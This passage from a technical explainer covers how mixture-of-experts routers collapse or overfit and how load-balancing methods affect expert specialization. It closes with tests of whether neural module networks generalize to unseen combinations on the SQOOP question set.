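| **yellow** | 7 | 6 | 4 |

1. Green has the smallest error on both kinds of point, so the router picks it for everything.
2. Only green trains. Its slope moves to 2, the best compromise, where its error is 1 on every point.
3. Red and yellow haven't moved, so their errors are still 3 or more. The router keeps choosing green.

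Green has become worse on the slope-1 points, but it is still the best module available. Any two of the modules could have fitted both lines perfectly.

To escape, the router has to try modules that currently look bad. If each trial on a slope-3 point moves yellow a tenth of the way towards the right slope, yellow needs 14 trials before it beats green there, giving a worse answer than green each time. Hard routing updates only the module the router chooses, whereas the 1991 mixtures also adjusted the losing experts slightly on each case.

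The router's estimates can also go out of date. A module that did badly on fish pictures early on may have since improved by training on tree pictures, but the router won't update its estimate until it sends the module fish pictures again.

### Why a neglected expert recovers slowly

A gate that uses the 1991 formula runs every expert, but it has a related problem. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked out how long a neglected expert takes to regain its weight once it has become the better choice. For two experts, the weight *p* of the neglected one grows at the rate

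d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²Δ

where Δ measures its advantage over the other expert. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) enters twice. Training changes the gate's scores in proportion to it, and a change in the scores then changes the weight in proportion to it again. With Δ fixed at 1, the time to reach a weight of one half is:

| starting weight | time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 6.6 |
| **0.01** | 54 |
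| **0.001** | 506 |

With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. If the other experts that the gate weights most heavily also perform worst, recovery time may grow only with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

Xu and colleagues also proved that in a simplified model where all inputs share one target and the experts keep learning, every expert's weight settles above zero, so collapse is never total. But a weight can stay very small for a long time, possibly longer than a real training run lasts. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) finds hysteresis in another two-expert model. Once feedback has tipped the load towards one expert, weakening the feedback to the level where the tipping began does not restore the balance. Both results suggest that collapse is easier to prevent than to reverse.

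### When unused experts are harmless

In the vowel studies, most experts ended up unused. Nowlan and Hinton counted this as helpful pruning, while later researchers treat it as a failure. One of Nowlan and Hinton's mixtures began with almost 3,600 weights, compared with about 1,200 in the single network, yet it did better on new speakers.

Either judgement can be right, depending on whether the remaining experts cover the task. Two or three experts were enough for four vowels, so nothing was lost when the others dropped out. In the two-line example, the task needs two modules and only one remains.

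Spare experts can even be useful because some will drop out. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) studies data from *m* separate groups, each with its own linear rule. Every expert has a centre in the input space, and the gate favours experts whose centres are near the input. If the centres start at randomly chosen data points, some groups may have no expert nearby. With six equally common groups, six random centres cover all the groups only 1.5 per cent of the time, while 16 centres do so about 70 per cent of the time.

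Candocia and colleagues proved that training succeeds with a number of experts proportional to *m* log *m*, provided the groups are far apart and each expert starts from a rough fit to the data around its centre. In their experiments, training succeeded without the rough fit, but when *m* was large, it rarely succeeded with only about *m* experts.

They also trained 16 experts on six equally common groups without any pressure to use the experts equally. All the runs succeeded, and the gate used the equivalent of 6.09 experts. Deleting the other ten or so did not reduce accuracy. These were small artificial problems, but they show that a system can concentrate on a few experts and still have one for every part of the task.

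### Three multipliers that fit noise

Routers can also fail by using too many routes. Rosenbaum and colleagues give an example with three modules that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. The router can chain up to three modules, with repeats allowed, which gives 39 routes with 19 different overall slopes.

Suppose the true relation is *y* = 0.3*x* and the measurements are noisy. The route "times 3, times 0.1" gives exactly the right slope, and a router that used it everywhere would ignore the noise. But a router that can choose a different route for each point can do better on the training data:

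| *x* | true value | measured value | route that fits the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.15 | 0.40 | × 0.8 |
| **1** | 0.30 | 0.10 | × 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.60 | 0.48 | × 3 × 0.1 × 0.8 |
| **3** | 0.90 | 0.90 | × 3 × 0.1 |

The training error is now zero. A new input of 0.6 would probably take the same route as 0.5, giving 0.48 instead of 0.18. The modules contain only three weights, too few to memorize much, but the router has memorized which route each training point takes.

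An ordinary network has some protection against overfitting because all inputs use the same weights, so fitting the noise in one training example disturbs the fit to others. A routing network that removes this interference loses that protection. A deep routing network also has so many routes that it can use a separate one for every few training examples.

Rosenbaum and colleagues observed overfitting in a routed network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The routed version and an ordinary version both got more than 99.5 per cent of the training examples right, but the routed version was about 10 per cent less accurate on test examples.

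### The flexibility dilemma

Rosenbaum and colleagues call the tension between collapse and overfitting the flexibility dilemma. Flexibility here means how finely the router can divide the inputs. At one extreme, the router treats all inputs alike (collapse), and at the other, it gives each training example its own route (overfitting). The usual remedies conflict, since anything that encourages varied routes also makes noise easier to fit.

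Routing by task label avoids much of the problem. If the router receives only the label, all inputs with that label take the same route, so noise in individual examples can't affect the route. Choosing modules for the 20 task labels of CIFAR-100 is also far easier than choosing them for every possible image.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the labels, both in training and in use. A router with one label per colour-shape pair also has no route for a new pair such as a red triangle, just as the 2018 design has no agent for a new task. Separate labels for "red" and "triangle" could each select a trained module, but they would give the router the division of the task that it was supposed to learn.

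### How much the labels helped

Rosenbaum and colleagues measured this on two datasets. The first was the set of five-way CIFAR-100 tasks from 2018, for which they routed the last layers of a small image network. The second was the Stanford Corpus of Implicatives, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may entail the second, contradict it, or do neither. The relation depends on verbs such as "manage" and "fail", and a label called a signature records how each verb behaves.

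On CIFAR-100, the results depended mainly on what information the router received:

| router | result |
|---|---|
| **separate routing table for each task label** | best accuracy |
| **one router without labels, any number of steps** | about 20%, the level of guessing |
| **no labels, at most three steps** | some training methods learned, but ended about 30% below routing by label |
| **learned grouping of images, then a routing table for each group** | as good as an unrouted network, usually with collapse |

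The sentence pairs have three possible answers, but the single router without labels settled on a fourth that existed only for technical reasons. It therefore scored zero, which is worse than guessing.

A fully collapsed router gives every input the same route, so it should do about as well as an ordinary network. The routers in the third row did worse even when they collapsed, so the unsettled routing seems to have damaged the modules as well. In the last row, the router's collapse can't be detected from the accuracy.

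The experiments also compared seven ways to train the router. Two estimate the reward from each module and choose the module with the highest estimate, except in a fixed share of random trials. The other five adjust the probability of each module and sample from these probabilities. With labels, the two estimate-based methods did best, and their lead grew when more layers were routed. The best of the other five was the weighted policy learner, the method from the 2018 routing network.

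The likely reason is that exploration causes interference. Suppose two modules are almost equally good for a task, and a router gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. It sends 49 per cent of the task's examples to the second module, where they disturb what that module is learning from other tasks. A router that picks the better module 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise chooses between the two at random, sends only 5 per cent there. When Rosenbaum and colleagues made one of the probability-based methods take its top choice more often, it learned more like the other two.

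Plain gradient descent worked best for training the modules' weights, while some popular refinements of it failed completely. Many of these refinements keep a running record of each weight's past gradients. In a routing network, a module's input can change drastically when a different module comes before it, so a record built up on one route can be misleading on another.

Rewarding varied routes made no visible difference on CIFAR-100. On the sentence pairs, it sped up learning but did not make the routes more varied. Rosenbaum later penalized low variety directly, but a small penalty did not prevent collapse and a large one made the router unstable. None of these studies included an extensive search for the best settings, so better results may be possible.

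Rosenbaum did find a partial substitute for labels. A component called a dispatcher read each sentence and assigned it to one of up to 20 groups, each with its own routing table. The figures are averages over five runs on the main test set:

| system | test accuracy |
|---|---|
| **unrouted, ignoring word order** | 57.3% |
| **unrouted, using word order** | 67.0% |
| **routed by learned dispatcher** | 71.4% |
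| **routed by signature** | 75.0% |

The dispatcher should be compared with the second row, since both used word order. Against that row it gained 4.4 points, about half the gain from the signatures. On longer sentences that nest one such verb inside another, the dispatcher scored 83.2 per cent and the signatures 75.4. But the networks had received further training on nested sentences before this test, so it did not test unseen combinations.

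### Alternating between assignment and training

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, prevented collapse without labels and without any reward or penalty for varied use. Their method adapts expectation-maximization, the technique that Jordan and Jacobs used for trees of experts, to hard choices. Each training example has a stored route, which is random at first, and training alternates between two stages:

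1. For a batch of examples, draw a few candidate routes from the router. Replace an example's stored route if a candidate scores higher.
2. Hold the stored routes fixed and take many gradient steps. The modules learn to give the right answers on the examples assigned to them, and the router learns to predict the stored routes from the inputs.

A route's score is the probability it gives to the right answer multiplied by the router's probability of choosing it. For one example, the candidates might compare as follows:

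| route | probability of the right answer | router's probability | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **module 1 (stored)** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| **module 2** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| **module 3** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The example moves to module 2 because the router rarely chooses module 3 for inputs like this one, even though module 3 fits it better. The second factor keeps similar inputs together and makes it harder to give each example its own route.

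The two-line data show why alternation helps. Suppose that after random assignment, slope-3 points make up 40 per cent of red's points, 50 per cent of green's and 60 per cent of yellow's. After training, the modules' slopes are 1.8, 2 and 2.2, whatever their initial values. Red is now the best module for the slope-1 points and yellow for the slope-3 points. If every point moves to its best module, the next round of training gives red a slope of 1 and yellow a slope of 3. Green goes unused, but the task needs only two modules.

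This works because every module trains before the router can learn to exclude it. Kirsch and colleagues stress the need for many gradient steps between reassignments. They also point out that collapsed networks fit the training data worse than the others, so they see collapse as an optimization failure that does not call for an extra penalty.

Two modules divided the work perfectly on an artificial task with two kinds of input, each needing a different linear rule. Kirsch and colleagues then trained small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, which has about 0.9 million words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, and lower is better.

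| training method | 1 of 5 modules | 1 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **alternating** | 236.8 | 229.7 | 236.3 | 246.5 |
| **rewards, no penalty for collapse** | 240.5 | 240.8 | 267.6 | 274.1 |

A network that always used the same module reached 247.4, and one that always used the same three reached 241.3. Using one well-chosen module out of 15 beat using three fixed ones, with about a third of the computation. But choosing three out of 15 was worse than using three fixed modules, so having more possible routes did not reliably help.

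By the end of training, the alternating method used all the modules, and some had recognizable specialties, such as numerals or the word after "the". But modules can be used equally often without specializing. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that several modules may learn the same thing, and the usual checks for collapse can't detect this because they only count how often the router picks each module.

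Learned routers can also overfit. Kirsch and colleagues trained a modular network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of ten kinds of object. It fitted the training images better than an ordinary network but was no better on test images, because the router had come to depend on specific features of the training images. A more constrained, convolutional router reduced the overfitting considerably, which supports the idea that the memorizing happens in the router.

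## Does load balancing help or hinder specialization?

Large language models with experts usually prevent collapse more directly than the alternating method does, by penalizing or correcting uneven use of the experts during training. Engineers adopted this practice, called load balancing, partly to stop collapse and partly to keep their hardware busy. Neither aim requires the experts to divide the task sensibly.

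### A few experts out of thousands

The layer these models use goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). Its designers wanted to increase capacity, not to handle new combinations. A network with more weights can store more, but in a monolithic network each added weight also adds computation for every input. A sparse layer may contain thousands of experts but runs only *k* of them for each word, so the computation the experts require depends on *k* and not on their total number.

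One network serves as both gate and router, and it works in four steps:

1. It computes a score for each expert from the input.
2. It adds random noise to each score. Training also adjusts how large the noise is.
3. It keeps the *k* highest noisy scores and discards the rest.
4. It turns the remaining scores into weights by the 1991 formula and adds up the chosen experts' outputs with those weights.

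Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2, and *k* is 2. Without noise, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If noise lowers the second score to 1.4 and raises the third to 1.7, the first and third run instead, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. So an expert that scores just below the top *k* still gets some training.

Shazeer and colleagues compared models that all needed about 8 million operations per word. On a set of news sentences, the model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24 per cent lower than that of models with no extra capacity. With 100 billion words of training text, perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 experts, where it was 39 per cent lower, but the improvement was smaller with 131,072.

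### Penalties for unequal use

To prevent collapse, Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training error, one for unequal importance and one for unequal load. An expert's importance is the sum of its gate weights over a batch of examples, and its load is the number of examples it receives. Experts with equal importance can have different loads. An expert that receives 10 examples with a weight of 0.9 each has an importance of 9, and so does one that receives 90 examples with a weight of 0.1 each.

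Each penalty is the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), multiplied by a strength that the designers choose. To measure an expert's load, the penalty adds up the probability that each example would go to that expert if the gate drew the expert's noise again. It uses this sum instead of a count of examples because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, while the noise makes the sum change smoothly.

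In one experiment, the layer had 256 experts and ran four per word:

| strength of importance penalty | strength of load penalty | perplexity | busiest expert's load, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| **0.01** | **0.01** | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| **0.1** | **0.1** | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| **1** | **1** | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Without load-balancing penalties, the busiest expert processed about 28 per cent of all words. Even weak penalties prevented this and lowered perplexity by about 4 points. Penalties a hundred times stronger spread the load more evenly but didn't lower perplexity further. So the model benefited from avoiding collapse, while further balancing mainly helped the hardware.

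Load balance affects speed because engineers place experts on different processors, and the next layer can't start until the slowest processor has finished. If four processors with one expert each share 800 tokens equally, each handles 200. If one expert instead gets 70 per cent of the tokens, its processor handles 560 and the step takes 2.8 times as long.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, ran only one expert per token and merged the two penalties into one loss:

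*L* = *N* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose four experts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average probabilities equal the shares. Then *L* = 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. Equal use gives 1, and sending every token to one expert gives 4. Whenever shares and probabilities agree, *L* equals 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the shares, so it measures the same unevenness as the older penalties.

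Training can adjust the probabilities smoothly but not the shares, so it treats the shares as fixed. In the example, moving 0.01 of average probability from the busy expert to another lowers *L* by 4 × 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.024. Fedus and colleagues multiplied *L* by 0.01 before adding it to the main error. This weight balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main task.

They also capped the number of tokens each expert could take at its equal share times a capacity factor. Excess tokens skip the layer. With 800 tokens and a factor of 1.25, each expert takes at most 250, so 310 of the busy expert's 560 tokens would skip the layer. With the balancing loss, the models typically dropped fewer than 1 per cent of tokens.

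### When one subtask supplies most of the data

The shares in that example could be a sign of collapse, but they could also be the right answer. Suppose that the data contain four subtasks, A to D, and that A supplies 70 per cent of the tokens. These are three ways to divide them:

| | expert 1 | expert 2 | expert 3 | expert 4 | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **one expert per subtask** | 70% A | 10% B | 10% C | 10% D | 2.08 |
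| **equal use** | 25% A | 25% A | 20% A, 5% B | 5% B, 10% C, 10% D | 1 |
| **collapse** | everything | nothing | nothing | nothing | 4 |

The balancing loss is lowest for the second row. That row splits A among three experts, so each has to learn A from only part of the data, and it puts three subtasks into expert 4, where they can interfere. But the loss is also much lower for the first row than for the third. Balancing therefore helps prevent collapse but hinders a division that follows the real proportions of the task.

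Having more experts removes some of the conflict. With ten experts, A can have seven and the other subtasks one each, so no expert has to mix subtasks. But A is still split across seven experts, and what one of them learns isn't available to the other six.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the problem to using one loss to serve both the model, which may need uneven specialization, and the hardware, which needs an even load. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that experts can produce very different outputs even when their loads are perfectly even. However, the proof allows groups of tokens to be chosen so that they are equal in size, while real subtasks differ in size.

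Load balancing can hinder training even when subtasks are equally common, if the experts can't be divided evenly among them. Candocia and colleagues trained a system of 16 experts that learned six equally common groups without a penalty for uneven use. When they added the penalty, fewer runs succeeded in the training time allowed. This is probably because each group supplies a sixth of the data, while each expert has to take a sixteenth. Each group then needs two and two-thirds experts, so some experts have to serve more than one group.

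### Balancing without a loss

Some earlier alternatives controlled the load by design. Hash routing assigns each token to an expert by a fixed rule, such as a random table that lists an expert for every word. Because the routing isn't learned, it can't collapse onto a few experts, but each expert specializes in an arbitrary set of words, regardless of what they mean in context.

Expert-choice routing, from 2022, reverses the selection by having each expert pick the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number. All experts then handle the same number of tokens, while the scores can still reflect what each one does well. A high-scoring token may get several experts and another none. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also points out a practical flaw, which is that the experts choose by comparing all the tokens in a sequence, but a model that is writing text doesn't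 yet have the later ones.

In 2024 Lean Wang and colleagues proposed a method that balances load without a balancing loss. The router still picks experts for each token, as is usual, but first adds a bias to each expert's score. After each training step, an expert's bias rises by a small fixed amount if the expert received too few tokens and falls by the same amount if it received too many. The weights for blending the experts' outputs still come from the original scores.

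For example, suppose a token scores 0.40 for an overloaded expert and 0.35 for an underused one, and each step lowers the first expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the second's by the same amount. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, so after 26 steps the token goes to the second expert, although the router's score is still higher for the first. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use this method.

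Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, measured how much each kind of balancing reduces specialization. They continued training OLMoE, an open language model with 64 experts per layer, either on a mixture of six kinds of text or on computer code alone. Then they calculated the mutual information, which is how much information the choice of expert gives about the kind of text. It is 0 if all kinds of text use the experts in the same proportions and 1.95 if the expert always identifies the kind. An "overload" of 0.34 means that the busiest expert received 34 per cent more tokens than an equal share.

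| balancing | mixed text: overload | mixed text: information | code only: overload | code only: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **none** | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.79 | 0.137 |
| **loss, strength 0.01** | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.29 | 0.110 |
| **bias, fixed steps** | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.074 |
| **bias, steps proportional to the imbalance** | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.074 |
| **fixed-step bias, switched off after training** | 0.87 | 0.147 | 4.14 | 0.110 |

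The biases evened out the load on mixed text with almost no loss of specialization, but on code alone they cut the information nearly in half. This is an extreme case of the 70 per cent example, because using the experts equally means spreading a single kind of text over all of them. The same biases also made expert use more similar across the other kinds of text, which accounts for about half of the loss.

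Switching off the bias restored more than half of the lost information, so the router had kept many of its preferences and the bias was overriding them. The model also predicted text slightly better without the bias, with perplexity falling from 2.19 to 2.17 on code and from 7.36 to 7.17 on the earlier mixture.

In the code-only columns, the loss barely balanced the load, though it seems to remove less information than the bias does. When Hou and Yurtsever raised the loss's strength to 0.4, it removed more information than the bias did and still left the load less even. So for a given degree of balance, the bias reduces specialization less.

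After five times as much training on code, perplexity on the earlier mixture was worse with the fixed-step bias (8.18) than with no balancing (7.53). Hou and Yurtsever suggest that the bias sends code to experts that had specialized in other text and overwrites what they had learned. If so, balancing brings back the interference that separate experts were meant to prevent.

### Balancing over the whole batch

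All these methods count each expert's use over a set of tokens, and the choice of set matters a great deal. Large models train on many processors at once, each handling a micro-batch of a few sequences, and most open training software computed the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. Since a micro-batch often contains only one kind of text, the loss pushed the router to spread the tokens of even a single program or French article evenly over all the experts.

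Suppose one processor's micro-batch contains only code and another's contains only French, and that two of four experts handle code while the other two handle French. If the load-balancing loss is computed within each micro-batch, the experts' shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, which heavily penalizes this specialization. If the loss is computed over both micro-batches together, every expert has a share of 0.25 and the loss is 1, its minimum.

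Qiu and colleagues therefore had the processors exchange their counts and computed the loss over the global batch, which is all the sequences in one training step. They tested this on three sizes of model:

| total weights | sequences balanced together | perplexity | score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3.4 billion** | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 |
| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 |
| **15 billion** | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 |
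| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 |
| **43 billion** | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 |
| | 128 | 5.779 | 57.3 |

Experts clearly specialized by subject only when load was balanced over the global batch rather than within micro-batches. With micro-batches, no expert processed more than 15 per cent of the tokens in either code or mathematics, and most experts were used about equally on English literature. With the global batch, many experts processed over 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. Three collections of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were also among the busiest for code.

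Qiu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the variety of text in a larger batch or from its more precise estimate of each expert's use. They estimated use from a random sample of the global batch no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch, so the gain came from the variety of the text. Cutting the strength of the load-balancing loss to a half or an eighth within micro-batches did not produce the same gain, and perplexity stayed above 8.15.

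The timing of balancing also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps, a model that balanced over 512 sequences from the start reached a perplexity of 7.199, and one that balanced over two reached 7.383. A model that switched from two to 512 after only 10,000 steps reached 7.283, so it got only part of the benefit. Routers seem to settle early, and a poor division at that stage seems hard to undo.

The bias method also does better when expert use is counted over more text. Its perplexity was 8.521 when Qiu and colleagues counted over four sequences and 8.080 over 512, slightly worse than the balancing loss in both cases. Some of the apparent advantage of replacing the loss with a bias may therefore have come from counting over more text. Global balancing can leave individual processors unevenly loaded at any moment, which made training of the largest model 5.8 per cent slower. Adding a very weak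 micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6 per cent.

### Varying the strength of balancing

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, ran the most systematic comparison, testing 98 combinations of load-balancing method, strength and number of sequences. They used equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, such as Korean, Thai and Arabic. The model had one layer of 32 experts, enough for four per language, and ran four experts per token. They measured purity, the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts.

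When they balanced load within single sequences, purity and equal use traded off almost linearly. Balancing over more sequences increased both. With enough sequences, they got similar results from a loss, a bias and two algorithms that assign tokens evenly. But they made the languages equally common so that balance and specialization would not conflict, which leaves the 70 per cent case untested.

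The result changed when Falke and colleagues capped the number of tokens each expert could process and dropped the excess. The best models were then those with strong balancing over few sequences, even though their experts were less specialized, because the harm from losing tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization.

They also built a router by hand that reserved four experts for each language. Sending every token to its own language's experts worked worse than learned routing. But doing so only for the half of the tokens most clearly tied to one language, and learning the routes for the rest, beat every fully learned router. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all the languages, so separate experts would each have to relearn them. Dividing the data by language was therefore useful for only half of the tokens, and none of the learned routers found this better division.

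Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, tried to increase specialization while keeping the load balanced. They argue that a balancing loss sends tokens to unsuitable experts, which makes the experts more alike and leaves the router with less basis for choosing between them. They kept this loss and added two others. One pushes the outputs of experts that process the same token closer to perpendicular, and the other pushes the router's scores for each expert to vary widely across tokens.

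Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 6,000 examples per benchmark, training only a small set of added weights. Their additions to the balancing loss reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45 per cent. In one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 44.8 per cent with the balancing loss alone to 50.9 per cent with the additions. The load in that model stayed equally balanced. The busiest expert's overload was 2.48 with or without the additions, compared with 6.14 when they removed the balancing loss.

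Guo and colleagues have weaker evidence that balancing itself reduces specialization. Models with no extra loss did better on the benchmarks than models with only the balancing loss. But they also report that the balancing loss gave better-separated clusters of tokens and more varied routing, which conflicts with their conclusion that the models without it were more specialized. Perpendicular outputs also show that experts do different things, but not that each one serves an identifiable subtask.

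### Equal use under different divisions

Equal use of experts is not evidence that they have specialized or that the task is divided correctly. Falke and colleagues trained three larger models, with 9.6 billion weights each, that balanced expert use over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All three used their experts almost equally, scoring about 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect balance. Yet the models that balanced over more sequences predicted text substantially better, especially on specialized material such as mathematics.

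Very unequal use of experts can also be harmless. When Hou and Yurtsever trained a model from scratch without balancing, first on books and then on code, the busiest expert in a typical layer was used for nearly nine tokens in ten. The model's perplexity was still 3.30, within the balanced models' range of 3.29 to 3.31. Shazeer and colleagues had found a large penalty for collapse, perhaps because a fully collapsed layer in their model would use only four of 256 experts, while one in Hou and Yurtsever's would still use eight of 64.

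A small example shows why the balancing loss can't tell a good division from a bad one. Suppose red squares, red circles, green squares and green circles are equally common, and a router sends each to one of two experts:

| routing rule | expert 1 | expert 2 | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **coin toss** | a random half | a random half | 1 |
| **by colour** | red | green | 1 |
| **by shape** | squares | circles | 1 |
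| **by pair** | red squares, green circles | red circles, green squares | 1 |

The coin toss produces no specialization. The last rule gives each expert a fixed set of inputs with no colour or shape in common. The two middle rules follow real features of the data, but they have the same weakness as using one expert per colour in the original grid. The two-module solution to that grid runs both modules on every input, so its loss is also 1.

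## Have learned routes solved new combinations of known parts?

Balanced use of the experts and visible specialties are only indirect evidence that a system can handle new combinations. The direct test is to leave some combinations out of training and then see whether the system can handle them. Several groups ran such tests between 2018 and 2021, and their experiments differ mainly in how much of the route people supplied. In some, a person decided how to connect the modules, while in others the system had to learn both the modules and their order.

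### Questions about pairs of characters

A neural module network answers a question by connecting small networks, called modules, in a layout that follows the question's structure. This layout takes the place of a learned route. In the original 2016 version, Jacob Andreas and colleagues designed modules by hand for jobs such as finding an object or comparing two things. A grammatical analysis of each question determined which modules to use and how to connect them.

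In *Systematic Generalization* (2018), Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues tested such networks on SQOOP, a set of visual questions. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks about two of them, such as whether A is left of B. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

In the hardest version, each character has only one partner in training, which is like filling one cell per row in the grid of colours and shapes. If A's partner is B, the training questions cover whether A is left of, right of, above or below B, but never whether A is left of C. There are 144 training questions, and the test uses the other 4,896. Both characters in a question always appear in the image. When the answer to "Is A left of B?" is "no", the image also contains something else that A is left of and something else that is left of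 B, so a network can't answer by looking at only one of the two characters.

The module networks used three modules, one for each part of the question, in one of two layouts:

```
Tree

 image --> module "A" --+
                        +--> module "left of" --> yes or no
 image --> module "B" --+

Chain

 image --> module "A" --> module "B" --> module "left of" --> yes or no
```

| system | test error with one partner per character |
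|---|---|
| **module network, tree** | close to 0 |
| **MAC, a general network that repeatedly attends to parts of the question** | 13.7% |
| **FiLM, a general network that uses the question to rescale its image features** | 34.7% |
| **module network, chain** | close to 50%, the level of guessing |

The tree and the chain had the same kinds of module, and people had assigned each module its word. Only the connections differed, yet the tree was almost perfect and the chain was useless. So having modules was not enough, and the chain did worse than networks with no built-in division of the question.

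### Why the layout mattered

The chain had enough capacity for the task, since it learned to answer the questions easily when Bahdanau and colleagues included every pair in training. Its problem was probably that its modules never learned a common format, as in the earlier example of English and French numbers. Module "B" receives the output of the module before it. When each character has only one partner in training, B has usually received input from only one or two other modules, so a question about C and B gives it a kind of input it was never trained on. Five trained chains also gave almost unrelated answers to the test questions, as one would expect if training had not determined those answers.

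In the tree, module "B" receives the image directly, whichever character comes first in the question. The "left of" module still has to combine two outputs that never appeared together in training. But it received outputs from every character's module during training, so it can learn to use the characters' positions and ignore their identities.

The chain improved to roughly the level of the general networks when every module received the image directly, in addition to the previous module's output. The plain chain failed even with 18 partners per character.

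Separate weights for each word mattered less than the layout. One type of module used a different set of weights for each word, so each character and relation in effect had its own module. Another type shared most of its weights across words and used the word only to rescale some features. Both types solved the hardest version of the task with the tree layout.

*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) found that separate weights helped when each image contained only two characters. Each character then appeared with fewer others in training, and the networks with separate modules did significantly better. With five characters per image, both types of network again generalized almost perfectly. On CLEVR-CoGenT, which tests pictures of familiar solid shapes in different colours from those in training, three module networks scored 72.7, 73.2 and 77.3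 per cent, so the near-perfect results on SQOOP did not carry over to a richer visual task.

### Learning the layout

Bahdanau and colleagues then let training choose between the tree and the chain. The system ran both layouts and averaged their answers:

*p*(yes) = *p*(tree) × *p*(yes | tree) + *p*(chain) × *p*(yes | chain)

Training could adjust *p*(tree), which started at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Each cell in this table gives the average test error over five runs, with the final value of *p*(tree) in brackets:

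| weights, and partners per character | start at 0.1 | start at 0.5 | start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **separate, 1 partner** | 31.9% (0.08) | 1.6% (0.56) | 0.2% (0.96) |
| **separate, 18 partners** | 4.0% (0.59) | 0.2% (0.99) | 0.1% (1.00) |
| **mostly shared, 1 partner** | 47.5% (0.00) | 0.8% (0.94) | 0.4% (1.00) |
| **mostly shared, 18 partners** | 5.1% (0.02) | 0.2% (1.00) | 0.1% (1.00) |

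All 20 runs that started at 0.9 kept the tree. Fifteen of the 20 that started at 0.5 settled on it, but only three of the 20 that started at 0.1 did. None of those three was in the hardest version, where the right layout matters most.

Learned routes generally face this difficulty because both layouts can fit the training questions, so the training error does little to favor the one that also works on new pairs. Even a starting probability of 0.1 for that layout is optimistic, as Bahdanau and colleagues point out, because a harder task would have far more than two possible layouts. Two earlier systems that learned to predict layouts needed several thousand examples of correct layouts before they could learn from answers alone.

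The system reached 1.6 per cent error even though it never settled on a layout, with *p*(tree) at 0.56. The tree's answer probably outweighed the chain's. If the tree gives the right answer a probability of 1, it contributes 0.56 to that answer, and the chain can contribute at most 0.44 to a wrong one. If the chain also puts all its probability on one answer but is wrong half the time, the average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) would be half of −log 0.56, or 0.29. The measured loss was 0.27.

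### Learning which word each module uses

In another version, people supplied the tree but not the assignment of words. Each of the three modules learned how much weight to give each word of the question. The table compares this version with MAC, which also learns which words to attend to but has no tree:

| partners per character | share of pairs in training | tree with learned words, error | MAC, error |
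|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| **2** | 6% | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| **18** | 51% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The module network lost its advantage when each character appeared with only one partner in training. A module that gives half its weight to "A" and half to "B" works perfectly in training, because those words always occur together. On a question about A and C, it receives a blend it was never trained on. In the runs that generalized well, one module attended mainly to the first character and another mainly to the second.

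Results improved greatly when each character had a second partner in training. Nine of ten runs were almost perfect, and the tenth had an error of 26 per cent. Training now included A with both B and D, so treating "A" as a separate part now helped to fit the training data.

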